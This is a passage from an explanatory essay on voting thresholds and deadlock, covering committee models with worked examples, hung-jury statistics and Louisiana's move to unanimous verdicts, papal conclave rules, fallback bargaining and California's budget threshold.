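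Most members prefer simple majority if they differ only in their preferences or only in their patience, so Chan and Suen don't claim that a supermajority is always better. Higher thresholds tend to cause too much discussion, which is a smaller fault than too little in Chan and Suen's example but may not be elsewhere. Chan and colleagues found that all members of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop discussion than use a rule such as unanimity. This works only if they can agree on who is moderate.

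Reshidi and colleagues tested these ideas in the laboratory in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (2021). Individuals and groups paid for evidence, either all at once or piece by piece, before choosing between two options. Buying it piece by piece left people better off, and behaviour came fairly close to the theory overall. One departure was that groups under simple majority made especially hasty and inaccurate decisions.

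In the model, members who want a lead of three pieces of evidence in the first round still want three in the twentieth. The participants instead lowered their standards over time, and their decisions became less accurate the longer they had been collecting evidence. Fatigue may therefore remove some of the accuracy that a high threshold should add, which matters when setting deadlines.

### When less evidence is better

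In these models, the only drawback of gathering evidence is the time it takes. Every juror wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent once the facts are clear, so learning more moves the jurors toward agreement. Learning more can increase disagreement when the facts are about which members will gain from a decision and which will lose.

Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, compared how much members of a voting group want information with its value to a person deciding alone. Their theory predicts that, relative to that value, information appeals more to a group whose members disagree beforehand and less when it would leave them disagreeing afterwards. Their experiment supports this for information that would also be worth having to a person deciding alone. Members who expect to be outvoted hope that new facts will change the others'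 minds, while those who expect to win could lose the vote if those facts do.

*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) shows how a deadline can help a group reach agreement. Two regions must both approve a railway. A firm will then open a factory in one of them, but nobody yet knows which. Both regions pay for the railway, but only the one with the factory benefits. Once the firm announces its choice, the other region will veto the railway for good, so the two can agree only while they are still uncertain. The railway is worth building wherever the factory goes, so the decision is judged by total benefit rather than correctness.

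Suppose the railway costs each region 25 points and the factory is worth 100. The factory has a 60% chance of going to region A and a 40% chance of going to region B. On average, the firm will announce its choice after ten days if it is A and after about four months if it is B. (These rates come from one of Ginzburg's examples, leaving out the cost of delay.) Today both regions expect to gain, A by 60 − 25 = 35 points and B by 40 − 25 = 15.

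Region A votes yes at once, because every day without an announcement from the firm makes it more likely that the factory is going to B. For the same reason, B prefers to wait. B votes yes only after 17 days of silence, when the chance that A will get the factory has fallen to 25% and A is about to withdraw its support. There is a 54% chance that the firm announces its choice before then, ending the railway project.

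Building has a total benefit of 50 points, so with a 46% chance of approval the regions can expect only 23, all of which goes to B. If they had to vote today or never, both would vote yes and share the full 50. A deadline therefore more than doubles the expected total, although it leaves region B about 8 points worse off. If either region can extend the deadline alone, B will do so and the gain from having one disappears.

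Raising the railway's cost can also make approval more likely. If it cost each region 50 points instead of 25, A would lose interest in less than five days and B would have to agree sooner. The chance of approval would rise from 46% to 77%, even though the project would have no total benefit. Decisiveness is therefore not a reliable sign of quality when members' interests conflict.

Ginzburg proves that in his model a compulsory waiting period never raises total benefit. A deadline raises it whenever the regions would otherwise delay, unless the project is expensive and the region that expects good news earlier is small. The result depends on both regions having a veto. If one region could approve the railway alone, the other's objections would no longer matter and the regions would have no reason to decide before the facts were known.

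Other kinds of learning require more time. Strulovici (2010) studied groups that learn by trying out a risky policy, whose effect on each member becomes clear only with experience. Under majority voting, they end the trial too early because members fear it will turn others into supporters of a policy that hurts them. A deadline would shorten the trial further.

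## Jury deadlock under different thresholds

American juries are the best-measured groups with a very high threshold. In nearly every state, all 12 jurors must agree to convict or acquit in a serious criminal case. If jurors voted independently, each with a 90% chance of voting guilty, they would deadlock in 72% of trials when a verdict required 12 votes and in 11% when it required 10. Actual juries that must be unanimous deadlock in about 6% of trials.

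### How often juries hang

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges about 3,576 jury trials for their book *The American Jury* (1966). *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, reports that the jury hung in 5.5% of them. The judges said they would have convicted in four fifths of the hung cases.

The National Center for State Courts repeated the count in the 1990s. *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) reports an average hung-jury rate of 6.2%, based on complete felony records from 30 courts in large urban areas. Los Angeles County had the highest rate, 14.8%, and Pierce County in Washington State had the lowest, 0.1%, although both have the same jury size and require the same number of votes for a verdict. Neither the make-up of the local population nor the crime rate explained the spread. Federal criminal trials, which also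 require unanimity, averaged 2.5% from 1980 to 1997.

Hung jury rates vary partly because courts count hung juries differently. For example, a jury that convicts on two charges and deadlocks on a third is hung under some definitions but not others. The researchers also studied 382 trials in four courts closely, and Hans and colleagues report the hung jury rates for those trials under three definitions.

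| Court | Hung on every charge | Hung on the first charge | Hung on any charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 11.7% | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix) | 3.3% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Bronx | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Washington, DC | 12.8% | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| All four | 7.5% | 9.6% | 12.8% |

Juries hang more often when the evidence is close. In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, juries hung in 10% of the cases that the judge thought close, and in only 2% of those that were clear and easy to follow. In the later study, no jury hung in the cases with the least ambiguous evidence. A high threshold therefore blocks verdicts mainly in close cases, where a verdict is also most likely to be wrong.

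Kalven and Zeisel found that juries in Oregon and Louisiana, where ten votes were then enough for a verdict, hung about half as often as juries in other states. They expected a reduction of about this size, because 42% of the 48 hung juries whose final votes they knew had only one or two holdouts and would have reached a verdict under a ten-vote rule. But the two states contributed only 64 trials, so their rate of about 3% amounts to two hung juries. Even at the 5.6% rate of the states requiring unanimity, 64 trials would produce two or fewer hung juries about 30% of the time. Justice Lewis Powell nevertheless relied on this comparison in 1972, when the US Supreme Court allowed states to keep non-unanimous verdicts.

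### Louisiana's change of threshold

Louisiana later provided a better test, because it raised the number of votes needed for a verdict from 10 to 12 while keeping the jury at 12 members. Nearly two thirds of voters approved the change in 2018, and it applied to crimes committed on or after 1 January 2019. In April 2020 the US Supreme Court required unanimity for convictions whatever the date of the crime. Several district attorneys had warned that hung juries would become more common.

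Hung juries did not become more common in Louisiana after the state began requiring unanimous verdicts. Death Penalty News' *Louisiana DAs warned unanimous verdicts would cause a slew of hung juries* (2024) reprints Gordon Russell's investigation for The Times-Picayune and The Advocate. The newspapers had already examined nearly 2,000 trials before twelve-member juries from 2011 to 2016, when ten votes were enough for a verdict, and found that 4.6% hung. For the period after the change, they obtained lists from seven busy judicial districts, which hold more than half of the state's jury trials. Of 542 juries, 24 (4.4%) failed to agree on at least one charge.

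If the old rule had been preventing 42% of deadlocks, as Kalven and Zeisel's figures imply, the deadlock rate should have risen to about 8%, or 43 hung juries instead of 24. The split votes under the old rule imply a much bigger rise. The Advocate's earlier review found 993 convictions by twelve-member juries, according to Biz New Orleans' *An Odd Louisiana Law Discriminates And Drives Incarceration*, and The New York Times' *When Jurors Are Silenced* put the share of split guilty verdicts at 40%. One or two jurors were therefore still voting not guilty at the end of roughly 400 trials, a fifth of the total. If all of them had held out under unanimity, about a quarter of trials would have hung.

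Lawyers on both sides told Russell that juries now deliberate for longer, and they suspect that many jurors who would have been outvoted under the old rule now end up agreeing with the majority. Michael Kennedy, a defence lawyer in New Orleans, had hoped that a single juror favouring acquittal would sometimes persuade the others, but said this had rarely happened.

Some juries also compromise, usually by convicting on a lesser charge. Russell's example is Kevin Tasker, who admitted shooting a friend and claimed self-defence. Eleven jurors settled fairly quickly on manslaughter, and one wanted murder. After about two and a half hours she gave way, and Tasker got 30 years instead of the automatic life sentence for murder. With q = 10, the eleven could have returned the same verdict without her, so the higher threshold only delayed it. In other cases a higher threshold may change the verdict,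 and the hung-jury rate doesn't measure this because a compromise counts as a decision.

Prosecutors have adapted too. James Stewart, the district attorney in Caddo Parish, said he is a little more careful in choosing jurors, and only two of 131 juries there hung. Scott Perrilloux, another district attorney, thought defendants now had more leverage in plea negotiations. If prosecutors settle more of their doubtful cases, the cases that reach juries are easier on average, and the rate of hung juries stays flat even though unanimity makes any given case harder to decide.

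The newspapers' figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The later trials come only from the seven districts that answered the request, and the article gives no earlier rate for those districts alone. Covid-19 also interrupted jury trials in 2020 and may have changed which cases went to court. Even if the cases were identical, a real rise of nearly two percentage points could go undetected in samples of this size. The figures do rule out, with reasonable confidence, the large increase in mistrials that the district attorneys expected.

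### First votes and final verdicts

Calculations with fixed probabilities treat the first ballot as the last. Real jurors switch, and they mostly switch towards the majority.

In the four-court study, jurors answered questionnaires after their trials about the first and final votes. Waters and Hans report in *A Jury of One* that when at least about two thirds of the jury agreed on the first vote, that side won nearly nine times in ten, whichever verdict it favoured. When the first vote was close, such as 6–6 or 7–5, 80% of juries still reached a verdict. Hans and colleagues found only two hung juries that had started with a strong majority. Kalven and Zeisel had noticed the same pattern, and concluded that one or two jurors rarely hold out to the end unless other jurors agreed with them at the beginning.

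This makes the number of final holdouts misleading. A jury that ends 11–1 may well have begun 7–5, and a lower threshold would have produced a verdict by ending deliberation while jurors were still changing their minds.

The minority on a jury's first vote sometimes wins. Of 89 juries with a strong first-vote majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, three convicted. This difference could be due to chance. It is much wider in experiments with mock juries, which act out a trial without a real defendant. There, a two-thirds majority for acquittal prevailed 94% of the time, while a two-thirds majority for conviction prevailed 67% of the time. Waters and Hans found no such advantage for acquittal majorities among real juries.

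The timing of the "first vote" also varied. Only about two in ten jurors said that their jury voted at the very start, and four in ten put the first vote in the middle of deliberations or later. Some persuasion had already taken place by then, so the figures understate the effect of discussion. About a quarter of jurors reported changing their minds during deliberations.

Jurors can vote with the group without being persuaded. The questionnaire asked what verdict each juror would have returned as a "one-person jury". By the most cautious of three measures, at least one member would have decided the case differently from the group in 38% of juries, and by another measure in 54%, though some jurors may have answered with the view they held before deliberating. If every private dissenter had refused to vote with the rest, deadlock would have been several times as common. Unanimity therefore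 shows only that no juror was willing to block the verdict.

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that jurors who blocked a verdict tended to find the police less believable, the defence stronger and the judge's instructions harder to understand than did dissenters who went along with the majority. Race and other demographic traits did not predict which juries hung.

Juries also have no fixed deadline. The judge decides when to stop and may send a divided jury back several times to try again, so T extends for as long as the judge thinks agreement is possible. This makes a decision more likely, but it also puts pressure on jurors in the minority.

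### Experiments that assign the threshold

Because states and prosecutors adapt to their voting rules, some researchers have given the same case to mock juries with different thresholds. Davis, Kerr and colleagues (1975), in *The decision processes of 6- and 12-person mock juries*, had 720 students hear a simulated rape trial in juries of six or twelve, under unanimity or a two-thirds rule. The threshold made little difference to the verdicts. Friedman and Shaver, in *The Effect on Jury Deliberations and Decisions in Mock Criminal Cases*, found that neither jury size nor threshold affected the conviction rate, but jurors participated least in the discussion in twelve-member juries that did not have to be unanimous.

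The threshold has clearer effects on how juries deliberate. The best-known experiment, reported in *Inside the Jury* (1983) by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, compared thresholds of 12, 10 and 8 votes in twelve-person juries. According to Povilonis's summary of this kind of research, juries that could decide by majority were more likely to hold a formal ballot within the first ten minutes, and then voted often until they reached a verdict. Juries that had to be unanimous delayed the first vote and went through the evidence more thoroughly. Munsterman, in *Hung Juries*, calls the majority-rule style "verdict-driven".

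This is a good reason to doubt that a ten-vote jury behaves like a unanimous one with the holdouts removed. Once ten members agree, the other two have nothing to bargain with. How much accuracy is lost is another matter, since mock juries under different thresholds mostly return the same verdicts. (In the four-court study, juries that voted early were also more likely to hang, so an early ballot may harden positions when everyone's vote is still needed.)

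The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) reports the largest British experiment, which used 64 mock juries. Some decided by simple majority, as Scottish criminal juries then did, and the others needed 10 votes of 12 or 13 of 15. Only the second group could deadlock. According to Scottish Legal News' *Scottish government goes on the road to seek views on jury research*, the researchers suggested that requiring near-unanimity might tilt more jurors towards acquittal. Deliberations averaged 45 minutes, with a limit of 90. Their length depended more on the trial (37 minutes for an assault, 54 for a rape) than on the size of the jury. According to the government report, the experiment had too few juries to detect anything but large effects on verdicts.

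Mock juries are also a poor guide to how often real ones deadlock. Time limits cut off arguments that a real jury would finish, which makes deadlock look too common. But volunteers may give way more easily when nobody will go to prison, which would make it look too rare. Volunteers also differ from ordinary jurors. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* reports that 87% of 1,175 real jurors surveyed said they would have opted out had service been voluntary.

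### Twelve votes to convict, ten to acquit

A two-way decision can have a different threshold for each side, though most of this research treats the threshold as a single number. The question became practical in the United States with *Ramos v. Louisiana*. A jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos in 2016 by ten votes to two, and he received a life sentence without parole. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in April 2020 that the constitutional right to a jury trial requires a unanimous vote to convict. A second jury unanimously acquitted Ramos at his retrial (Snowden 2026).

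The *Ramos* ruling relied partly on the history of the state rules. Louisiana's constitutional convention of 1898 wrote a nine-vote rule so that white majorities could ignore Black jurors, and Oregon adopted a ten-vote rule in 1934 after a single juror blocked the murder conviction of a Jewish defendant. Prisoners whose appeals had already ended did not benefit from the ruling, and CBS News' *How can you win?* found some of them still in the Louisiana State Penitentiary in November 2026.

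The Court did not decide whether acquittals must be unanimous too. According to *State v. Ross*, a trial judge in Oregon thought the tainted rule should be dropped altogether, but the state's supreme court still allowed acquittal by ten votes. The Supreme Court of Louisiana held in *State of Louisiana v. Felton Thompson* (2025) that ten jurors can still acquit in serious cases if the alleged crime took place before 2019. Oregon is therefore the only state with unequal thresholds for new crimes.

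Povilonis wants other states to follow. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the defendant need not prove anything, yet under unanimity either side can force a mistrial by convincing one juror. A mistrial also helps the prosecution more, because it can try again knowing the defence's case, while the defendant may wait in jail. After a hung jury, prosecutors drop only about 22% of cases, and about 31% end in a guilty plea.

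In a September 2026 trial, a Massachusetts jury could not agree on whether Lindsay Clancy was criminally responsible for killing her three young children (WBRZ, *Mistrial formally declared in Lindsay Clancy trial*, 2026). The foreperson later said that one juror had blocked an acquittal on grounds of insanity, although he had admitted to having a reasonable doubt (WBRZ, *Holdout juror in Lindsay Clancy trial said he had reasonable doubt*, 2026). If Massachusetts had accepted acquittals by ten votes, the other eleven jurors could have acquitted her.

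In *The unpopular vote*, Snowden (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the case, that holdout jurors and unanimity safeguard due process. This argument is strong for convictions but weaker here if the foreperson is right, because a juror with a reasonable doubt is supposed to vote for acquittal.

A more serious objection to non-unanimous verdicts is that they can override minority jurors. An Oregon judge imagined ten white jurors acquitting a white police officer of killing an unarmed Black person, over the votes of two Black jurors. Povilonis replies that unanimity permits a worse and more likely outcome, in which a single white juror blocks eleven Black jurors from acquitting a Black defendant. His claim that this is more likely is hard to believe, since few American juries have eleven Black members. His reply would be stronger if it said only that any one prejudiced juror can block an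 acquittal under unanimity, whoever the other eleven are.

Critics can also point to the guilty defendants whom a lower threshold would free. Povilonis answers with invented trials in which jurors should convict only if they are more than 95% sure. If ten jurors are 93% sure and two are 96% sure, a ten-vote rule would acquit a defendant who is probably guilty. But every state would also acquit him if all twelve jurors were 93% sure. If ten jurors instead think guilt is only 5% likely and two think it is 96% likely, a unanimity rule produces a mistrial for a defendant who is probably innocent. The comparison is fair, but nobody knows how many real 10–2 splits resemble the last example.

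The reform would also affect fewer trials than Povilonis implies. He suggests that a ten-vote rule could solve most of the holdout problem because 42% of hung juries have only one or two holdouts, but most of those holdouts favour acquittal. Justice William Douglas calculated in 1972 from Kalven and Zeisel's figures that a ten-vote rule for both verdicts would add 4.25 convictions for every acquittal it added, if jurors' votes stayed the same.

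| Votes needed to convict / acquit | Hung juries that would convict | Hung juries that would acquit | Still hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 / 10 | 34% | 8% | 58% |
| 12 / 10 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The 8% is four juries out of 48, so the true share could easily be half or double that. Of the roughly 8,000 hung juries a year that Povilonis cites, 8% would be about 640 defendants. The same table shows why a ten-vote rule mainly helps the prosecution, even though it applies to both verdicts.

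Povilonis allows one exception, when the defendant bears the burden of proving a defence. He suggests accepting a 10–2 acquittal only after the jury has deliberated for a set time, as English courts do for both convictions and acquittals, to address the worry that ten jurors would stop listening to the other two.

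## Opposed camps and thresholds that change with time

Some jurors who aren't persuaded vote with the majority because they are tired of deliberating. When two camps want different options and delay hurts everyone, the camp that tolerates the delay longer may win. Economists call this a *war of attrition*.

*Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019) extends Kwiek's earlier model. A committee must choose between two candidates, and each member privately knows which one they prefer and by how many points. Once a clock starts, each member loses one point per minute while holding out. Members can withdraw their opposition to the other candidate at any time, which stops their losses but can't be undone. A candidate wins once fewer than n − q + 1 members, the number needed to block, still oppose them.

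If nobody can see who has given up, members differ only in how much they care, and those who care more wait longer. With n = 9 and q = 7, three members can block, so a camp loses when its third most determined member gives up. Under unanimity, one member can block, so a camp loses only when its most determined member gives up. With q = 5, blocking takes five members, which only one camp can have, so the larger camp wins at once.

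Suppose five members want Ada, with intensities of 12, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and four want Bruno, with intensities of 8, 7, 6 and 5. Bruno's supporters would gain 26 points in total if their candidate won, and Ada's would gain 18.

| Threshold q (n = 9) | Members needed to block | Intensity of the member who decides for Ada's camp | Intensity of the member who decides for Bruno's camp | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
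| 5 | 5 | 1 | none | Ada |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Bruno |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Bruno |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Bruno |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 8 | Ada |

Simple majority picks Ada because it ignores intensity. Unanimity also picks her, because one stubborn supporter outlasts everybody in the other camp.

If all n members are ranked from most to least determined, the winner is the first camp to reach n − q + 1 members, counting from the top. This gives the same result as a simple majority vote among the 2(n − q) + 1 most determined members. Raising q therefore leaves the decision to fewer but more determined members. In a group of nine, all nine decide when q = 5, the top five when q = 7 and only the most determined member when q = 9.

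The next table averages over many decisions. Each member is equally likely to want either candidate. Intensities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points, so mild preferences are common and very strong ones are rare. Total benefit here is the sum of the intensities of the members whose candidate wins. Tossing a coin would give 45 points, and always choosing the better candidate would give 61.7.

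| Threshold q (n = 9) | Members who in effect decide | Total benefit before waiting costs | Waiting costs | Total benefit after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 57.3 | 0 | 57.3 |
| 6 | 7 | 58.5 | 2.6 | 55.9 |
| 7 | 5 | 59.5 | 5.1 | 54.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 60.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 59.1 | 9.1 | 50.0 |

Eight votes is therefore the best threshold if only the choice matters, and simple majority is best if the members' time counts too. Kwiek and colleagues argue that cardinals' discomfort during a papal election matters little compared with the quality of the choice for the Church, and they say the same of jurors. This argument is reasonable for a committee that decides on behalf of many other people, but not for nine colleagues spending their own evenings on a matter that affects only them.

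Leaving waiting costs aside, the best threshold is higher when more of a group's members are nearly indifferent and a few care a great deal. If everyone cared equally, simple majority would be best even without waiting costs. Kwiek's *Efficient Voting with Penalties* finds that waiting contests can do better than simple majority but are generally not the most efficient way to account for how strongly people care. For a higher threshold to make up for its waiting costs, the strength of preferences would have to vary more than it does in the table.

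### When members can see the count

Committee members can usually see how many people are still holding out on each side, and expectations can then decide the contest. If everyone believes that Ada's supporters will never give up, Bruno's supporters should give up at once to avoid the wait, and the belief proves correct. The opposite belief would also prove correct. Theory alone doesn't determine which camp will win, so Kwiek and colleagues ran experiments.

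The groups had three members, always split two against one, and needed unanimity to decide. Intensities ranged from 1 to 60 points, with an average of 12.8 and a median of 6. Simple majority would produce an average total benefit of 25.7 points, and always choosing the option with the larger total benefit would produce 30.2. If nobody saw the count, the theory predicted 30.0 points before subtracting waiting costs and 22.1 after.

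The waiting contest chose the better option more often than simple majority would have. Showing members the count without letting them talk led to worse choices and longer waits. Free discussion among all three members shortened the waits but made the choices worse, because members cooperated to save time instead of showing how much they cared. When only the two allies could talk to each other, choices improved but delay changed little. One of the two allies tended to give up early, since the other could still block alone, and this evened up the sides.

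### When the smaller camp pushes harder

In *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2007), members act once rather than over time. Each member names one of two options or declares themselves neutral, and a neutral member counts as a supporter of both. Every member prefers either option to deadlock. An option is eligible if it has at least q supporters. If only one option is eligible, the group adopts it. If both are, a coin toss decides, and if neither is, the group deadlocks.

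In the committee of nine with q = 7, three people who name Ada are enough to block Bruno. One of Ada's supporters is therefore pivotal only if exactly two others name her. What happens next depends on the other camp:

- If two or fewer members name Bruno, staying neutral leads to a coin toss, while naming Ada guarantees that she wins.
- If three or more members name Bruno, staying neutral lets him win, while naming Ada causes a deadlock.

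Let v be the value of a member's favourite and v′ the value of the other option, with deadlock worth 0. Speaking up for the favourite gains (v − v′)/2 in the winnable case and loses v′ in the deadlock case. A member should speak up if the probability of the deadlock case divided by that of the winnable case is at most (v − v′)/(2v′). A member who values the options at 10 and 4 should speak up only if the deadlock case is at most 0.75 times as likely as the winnable one. This limit rises as v grows relative to v′, so members with a stronger relative preference accept a greater risk of deadlock.

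Each camp's willingness to speak up depends on how outspoken it expects the other to be. If Bruno's supporters expect Ada's to be outspoken, more of them stay neutral, which makes it safer for Ada's supporters to speak up. Eliaz and colleagues prove that there is always a stable outcome in which the camp that is likely to be larger is also the more outspoken. But there may also be one in which the smaller camp is more outspoken, and in any such outcome the smaller camp wins more often than the larger one. This is because members speak up readily only if they expect little opposition, so the more outspoken camp must also have more voices in total.

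Let p be each member's chance of belonging to the smaller camp. An outcome that favours the smaller camp must exist if three conditions hold:

- The threshold is a supermajority short of unanimity.
- The smaller camp's expected share, p, is greater than 1 − q/n, the share needed to block.
- The group is large enough.

In one example, p is 40% and the threshold is three quarters. A group of four has only the outcome that favours the larger camp, but an outcome that favours the smaller camp also appears when the group reaches 12. Eliaz and colleagues say that, for one common family of distributions, about ten members are typically enough for this second outcome to appear. If p is below 1 − q/n, large groups have no outcome that favours the smaller camp.

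A higher threshold does not always help the smaller camp. In a group of 1,000 with p = 40% and one particular distribution of intensities, an outcome that favours the smaller camp exists when q = 700 but not when q = 990. A higher threshold makes blocking easier for both camps, so speaking up is more likely to cause a deadlock. Under unanimity, whether an outcome that favours the smaller camp exists depends on the distribution of intensities.

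In the model, a minority can prevail, but the outcome that favours the majority is also possible, and which one occurs depends on what members expect of each other. When one member switches per round, by contrast, an opening majority that can reach q in time always wins.

The option to stay neutral matters more as groups grow. If members have that option and the threshold is short of unanimity, the chance of deadlock in a large group stays below 1, and in some outcomes it falls to zero. If members must choose one of the two options, a large group is almost certain to deadlock in some outcomes.

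A chair's bias can also backfire. Suppose the two camps are equally likely to be the larger, q = 7, and everyone knows that the chair will choose Bruno whenever both candidates are eligible. Bruno's supporters then have no reason to speak up, because that could only cause a deadlock, while Ada's supporters have good reason to. As a result, Ada wins whenever at least three of the nine members prefer her, which happens 91% of the time.

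### Papal conclaves

The cardinals who elect a pope vote repeatedly, with no deadline, and the post stays empty until they succeed. In the 1996 constitution *Universi Dominici Gregis*, John Paul II kept the traditional threshold of two thirds but allowed it to fall. The cardinals were to hold one ballot on the opening afternoon and up to four on each following day. After three days without a result, they would pause for up to a day, then hold three series of seven ballots with further pauses between them. If these failed, an absolute majority of the cardinals could decide how to proceed. They could let an absolute majority elect the pope, with or without limiting the vote to the two leading candidates.

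The threshold could therefore fall after 33 or 34 ballots, or about 13 days, according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Pope says two-thirds majority always needed to elect pope*. With 133 cardinals, it would drop from 89 votes to 67, so any bloc of 67 could refuse every compromise and wait for the lower threshold.

Benedict XVI ended this possibility in June 2007. In his letter, which the Holy See (2007) published in Latin, he explained that John Paul II had received many weighty requests to restore the traditional rule, but he did not discuss strategy. Under the new rule, the same long series of ballots leads to a day of prayer and then to a run-off between the two leading candidates, who may not vote in it. In *Normas Nonnullas*, Benedict XVI (2013) confirmed that the votes of two thirds of the cardinals present and voting are always necessary.

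This removes the reward for waiting but can cause deadlock. With 133 cardinals, 131 would vote in the run-off and the winner would need 88 votes. If they split 70 to 61, neither side could win and nobody could suggest a third candidate. The cardinals would be in the waiting contest that Kwiek and colleagues describe, which only the burden of delay could end. Earlier rules made that burden heavier over time. According to a history that Kwiek and colleagues quote, the rules Gregory X introduced in 1274 made cardinals sleep in one room and, after five days, gave them only bread, water and a little wine.

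No recent conclave has come close to testing either rule. For much of the past century, conclaves took between three and 14 ballots (OPB, 2025). In May 2025, a record 133 cardinals took part, and the winner needed at least 89 votes (Good Morning America, 2025). They elected Leo XIV in four ballots over two days (Euronews, 2025).

The only conclave under the 1996 rule, in 2005, also took four ballots. The rule may still have made a difference, because cardinals who expect to lose after 33 ballots have a reason to give way on the fourth. The ballots are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any did.

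### Waiting for the threshold to fall

A small example shows why a fall in the threshold can matter long before it happens. Five of the nine committee members want Ada and four want Bruno, and both camps would accept Chen as a compromise. Each member gets 10 points if their favourite wins, 7 for Chen, 2 for the other camp's favourite and 0 if the post stays empty. Each member loses 1 point for every round of delay. The committee has three rounds, with q = 7 in the first two and q = 5 in the last.

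| Round | Threshold q | Ada wins: her supporters get | Ada wins: Bruno's supporters get | Chen wins: everyone gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 |

In the third round, Ada's five supporters can appoint her without any other votes. In the second round, they turn down Chen, who is worth 6 points to them, because waiting for Ada is worth 8. Bruno's supporters know this and would rather have Ada now, for 1 point, than a round later, for 0, so the committee appoints Ada in the second round if it gets that far. In the first round, Ada's supporters again refuse Chen, so Bruno's supporters do best to vote for Ada at once and get 2 points.

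Ada therefore wins in the first round, with at least seven votes. The official threshold is seven, but the result is the same as under a threshold of five. Nobody waits, so the minutes show a quick decision with broad support. Choosing Chen would have produced a higher total benefit, 63 points against 58 for Ada. If q had stayed at 7, either camp could have blocked the other's favourite, and Chen would have been the obvious compromise.

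The majority's refusal to compromise is credible as long as each member would lose less from a round of delay than the 3 points they would lose by accepting Chen. All five must also stay together, because four votes are not enough even in the last round.

Uncertainty about whether q will fall can restore the minority's influence. Suppose q falls in the third round only with probability r, and the committee otherwise settles on Chen in that round. By waiting until then, each of Ada's supporters gets 5 + 3r points on average, and each of Bruno's gets 5(1 − r). If r is below 60%, Bruno's supporters get more than 2 points by waiting, so they refuse Ada in the first round. Ada's supporters would get less than 7 by waiting, so they accept Chen.

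The threshold for English juries also falls, from twelve votes to ten after at least two hours. This gives a majority less reason to wait than the 1996 conclave rule did, because the lower threshold is still 83%. A camp of seven jurors gains nothing by waiting out the two hours, but a camp of ten can stop listening to the other two well before then. Judges normally tell jurors to ignore the possibility of a majority verdict until the court gives them further directions. Two hours is a minimum, so even jurors who know the rule can't be sure when it will apply.

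In Illinois, the threshold rises instead. Under the state constitution, a bill passed by 31 May can take effect at once with a simple majority, which is 60 of 118 votes in the House of Representatives and 30 of 59 in the Senate. A bill passed later can't take effect before June of the following year unless three fifths of each chamber vote for it, which takes 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate.

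If the threshold rises over time, a majority has a reason to vote early and its opponents have a reason to delay the vote. Suppose the committee of nine had q = 5 in the first two rounds and q = 7 in the third. Ada's supporters would appoint her in the first round. But if Bruno's supporters could prolong the discussion until the third round, the committee would probably settle on Chen, and Bruno's supporters would get 5 points each instead of 2, even after the deduction for delay. A group that raises its threshold over time therefore needs a rule to stop members from obstructing a vote.

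### Fallback bargaining

Another approach keeps q fixed and gradually widens the set of options each member accepts. In *Fallback Bargaining* (2001), Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour describe a procedure in which members rank all the options and start by supporting only their first choice. If no option has q supporters, everyone adds their second choice, then their third, and so on until one does. All members move down their rankings at the same speed, so nobody can win by conceding more slowly than the others.

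Suppose the committee of nine ranks four candidates as follows:

- Three members rank them Ada, Chen, Dana, Bruno.
- Two members rank them Ada, Dana, Bruno, Chen.
- Four members rank them Bruno, Chen, Dana, Ada.

| Choices counted | Ada | Bruno | Chen | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| First, second and third | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Ada wins if q is 5, Chen if it is 6 or 7, and Dana if it is 8 or 9. A higher threshold protects the least satisfied members. Four members get their last choice if Ada wins, two if Chen wins and none if Dana does. Brams and Kilgour prove that under unanimity the procedure always picks a winner whose lowest ranking by any member is as high as possible.

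A choice that everyone can accept can be worse by other measures. Dana is acceptable to everyone but is nobody's first choice, and a majority would choose Ada over each of the others in a head-to-head vote. If a first choice is worth 3 points, a second choice 2 and a third choice 1, the total benefit is 15 points for Ada, 14 each for Bruno and Chen, and 11 for Dana.

Members can also mark the point in their ranking below which they would prefer the default. If every member would rather leave the post empty than accept their third or fourth choice, Chen still wins with q = 6 or 7, but the committee deadlocks with q = 8 or 9.

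This option brings back the contest between stubborn camps. Suppose q = 7 and Bruno's four supporters pretend they would accept nobody else. Ada, Chen and Dana can then never get more than five supporters, so the other five members move down their rankings until all nine support Bruno. If Ada's five supporters also pretend they would accept only her, the committee deadlocks, which may be the worst result for everyone. Brams and Kilgour think this danger may deter members from exaggerating, especially when they don't know one another's rankings. The bluff would achieve nothing with q = 5, because Ada wins on first choices.

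## Budgets, laws and treaties with a deadline

Juries get new members for every case, but a legislature has to pass a budget year after year with many of the same people. If it changes its threshold, as California did in 2010, we can compare the dates of its budgets before and after the change.

### California's budgets

California voters adopted the two-thirds threshold in 1933, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Until 1962 a simple majority was enough if spending outside schools rose by no more than 5%, though legislators seldom used that exception. A two-thirds vote required 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 members of the Assembly, the lower house, according to the California Budget & Policy Center.

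In November 2010 California voters passed Proposition 25, which lowered the threshold for the budget to a simple majority of each house (21 senators and 41 Assembly members) but left it at two-thirds for taxes. Under the measure, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2010), legislators who miss the constitutional deadline of 15 June lose their salary and expenses for every day until they send the governor a budget, and cannot recover the money later.

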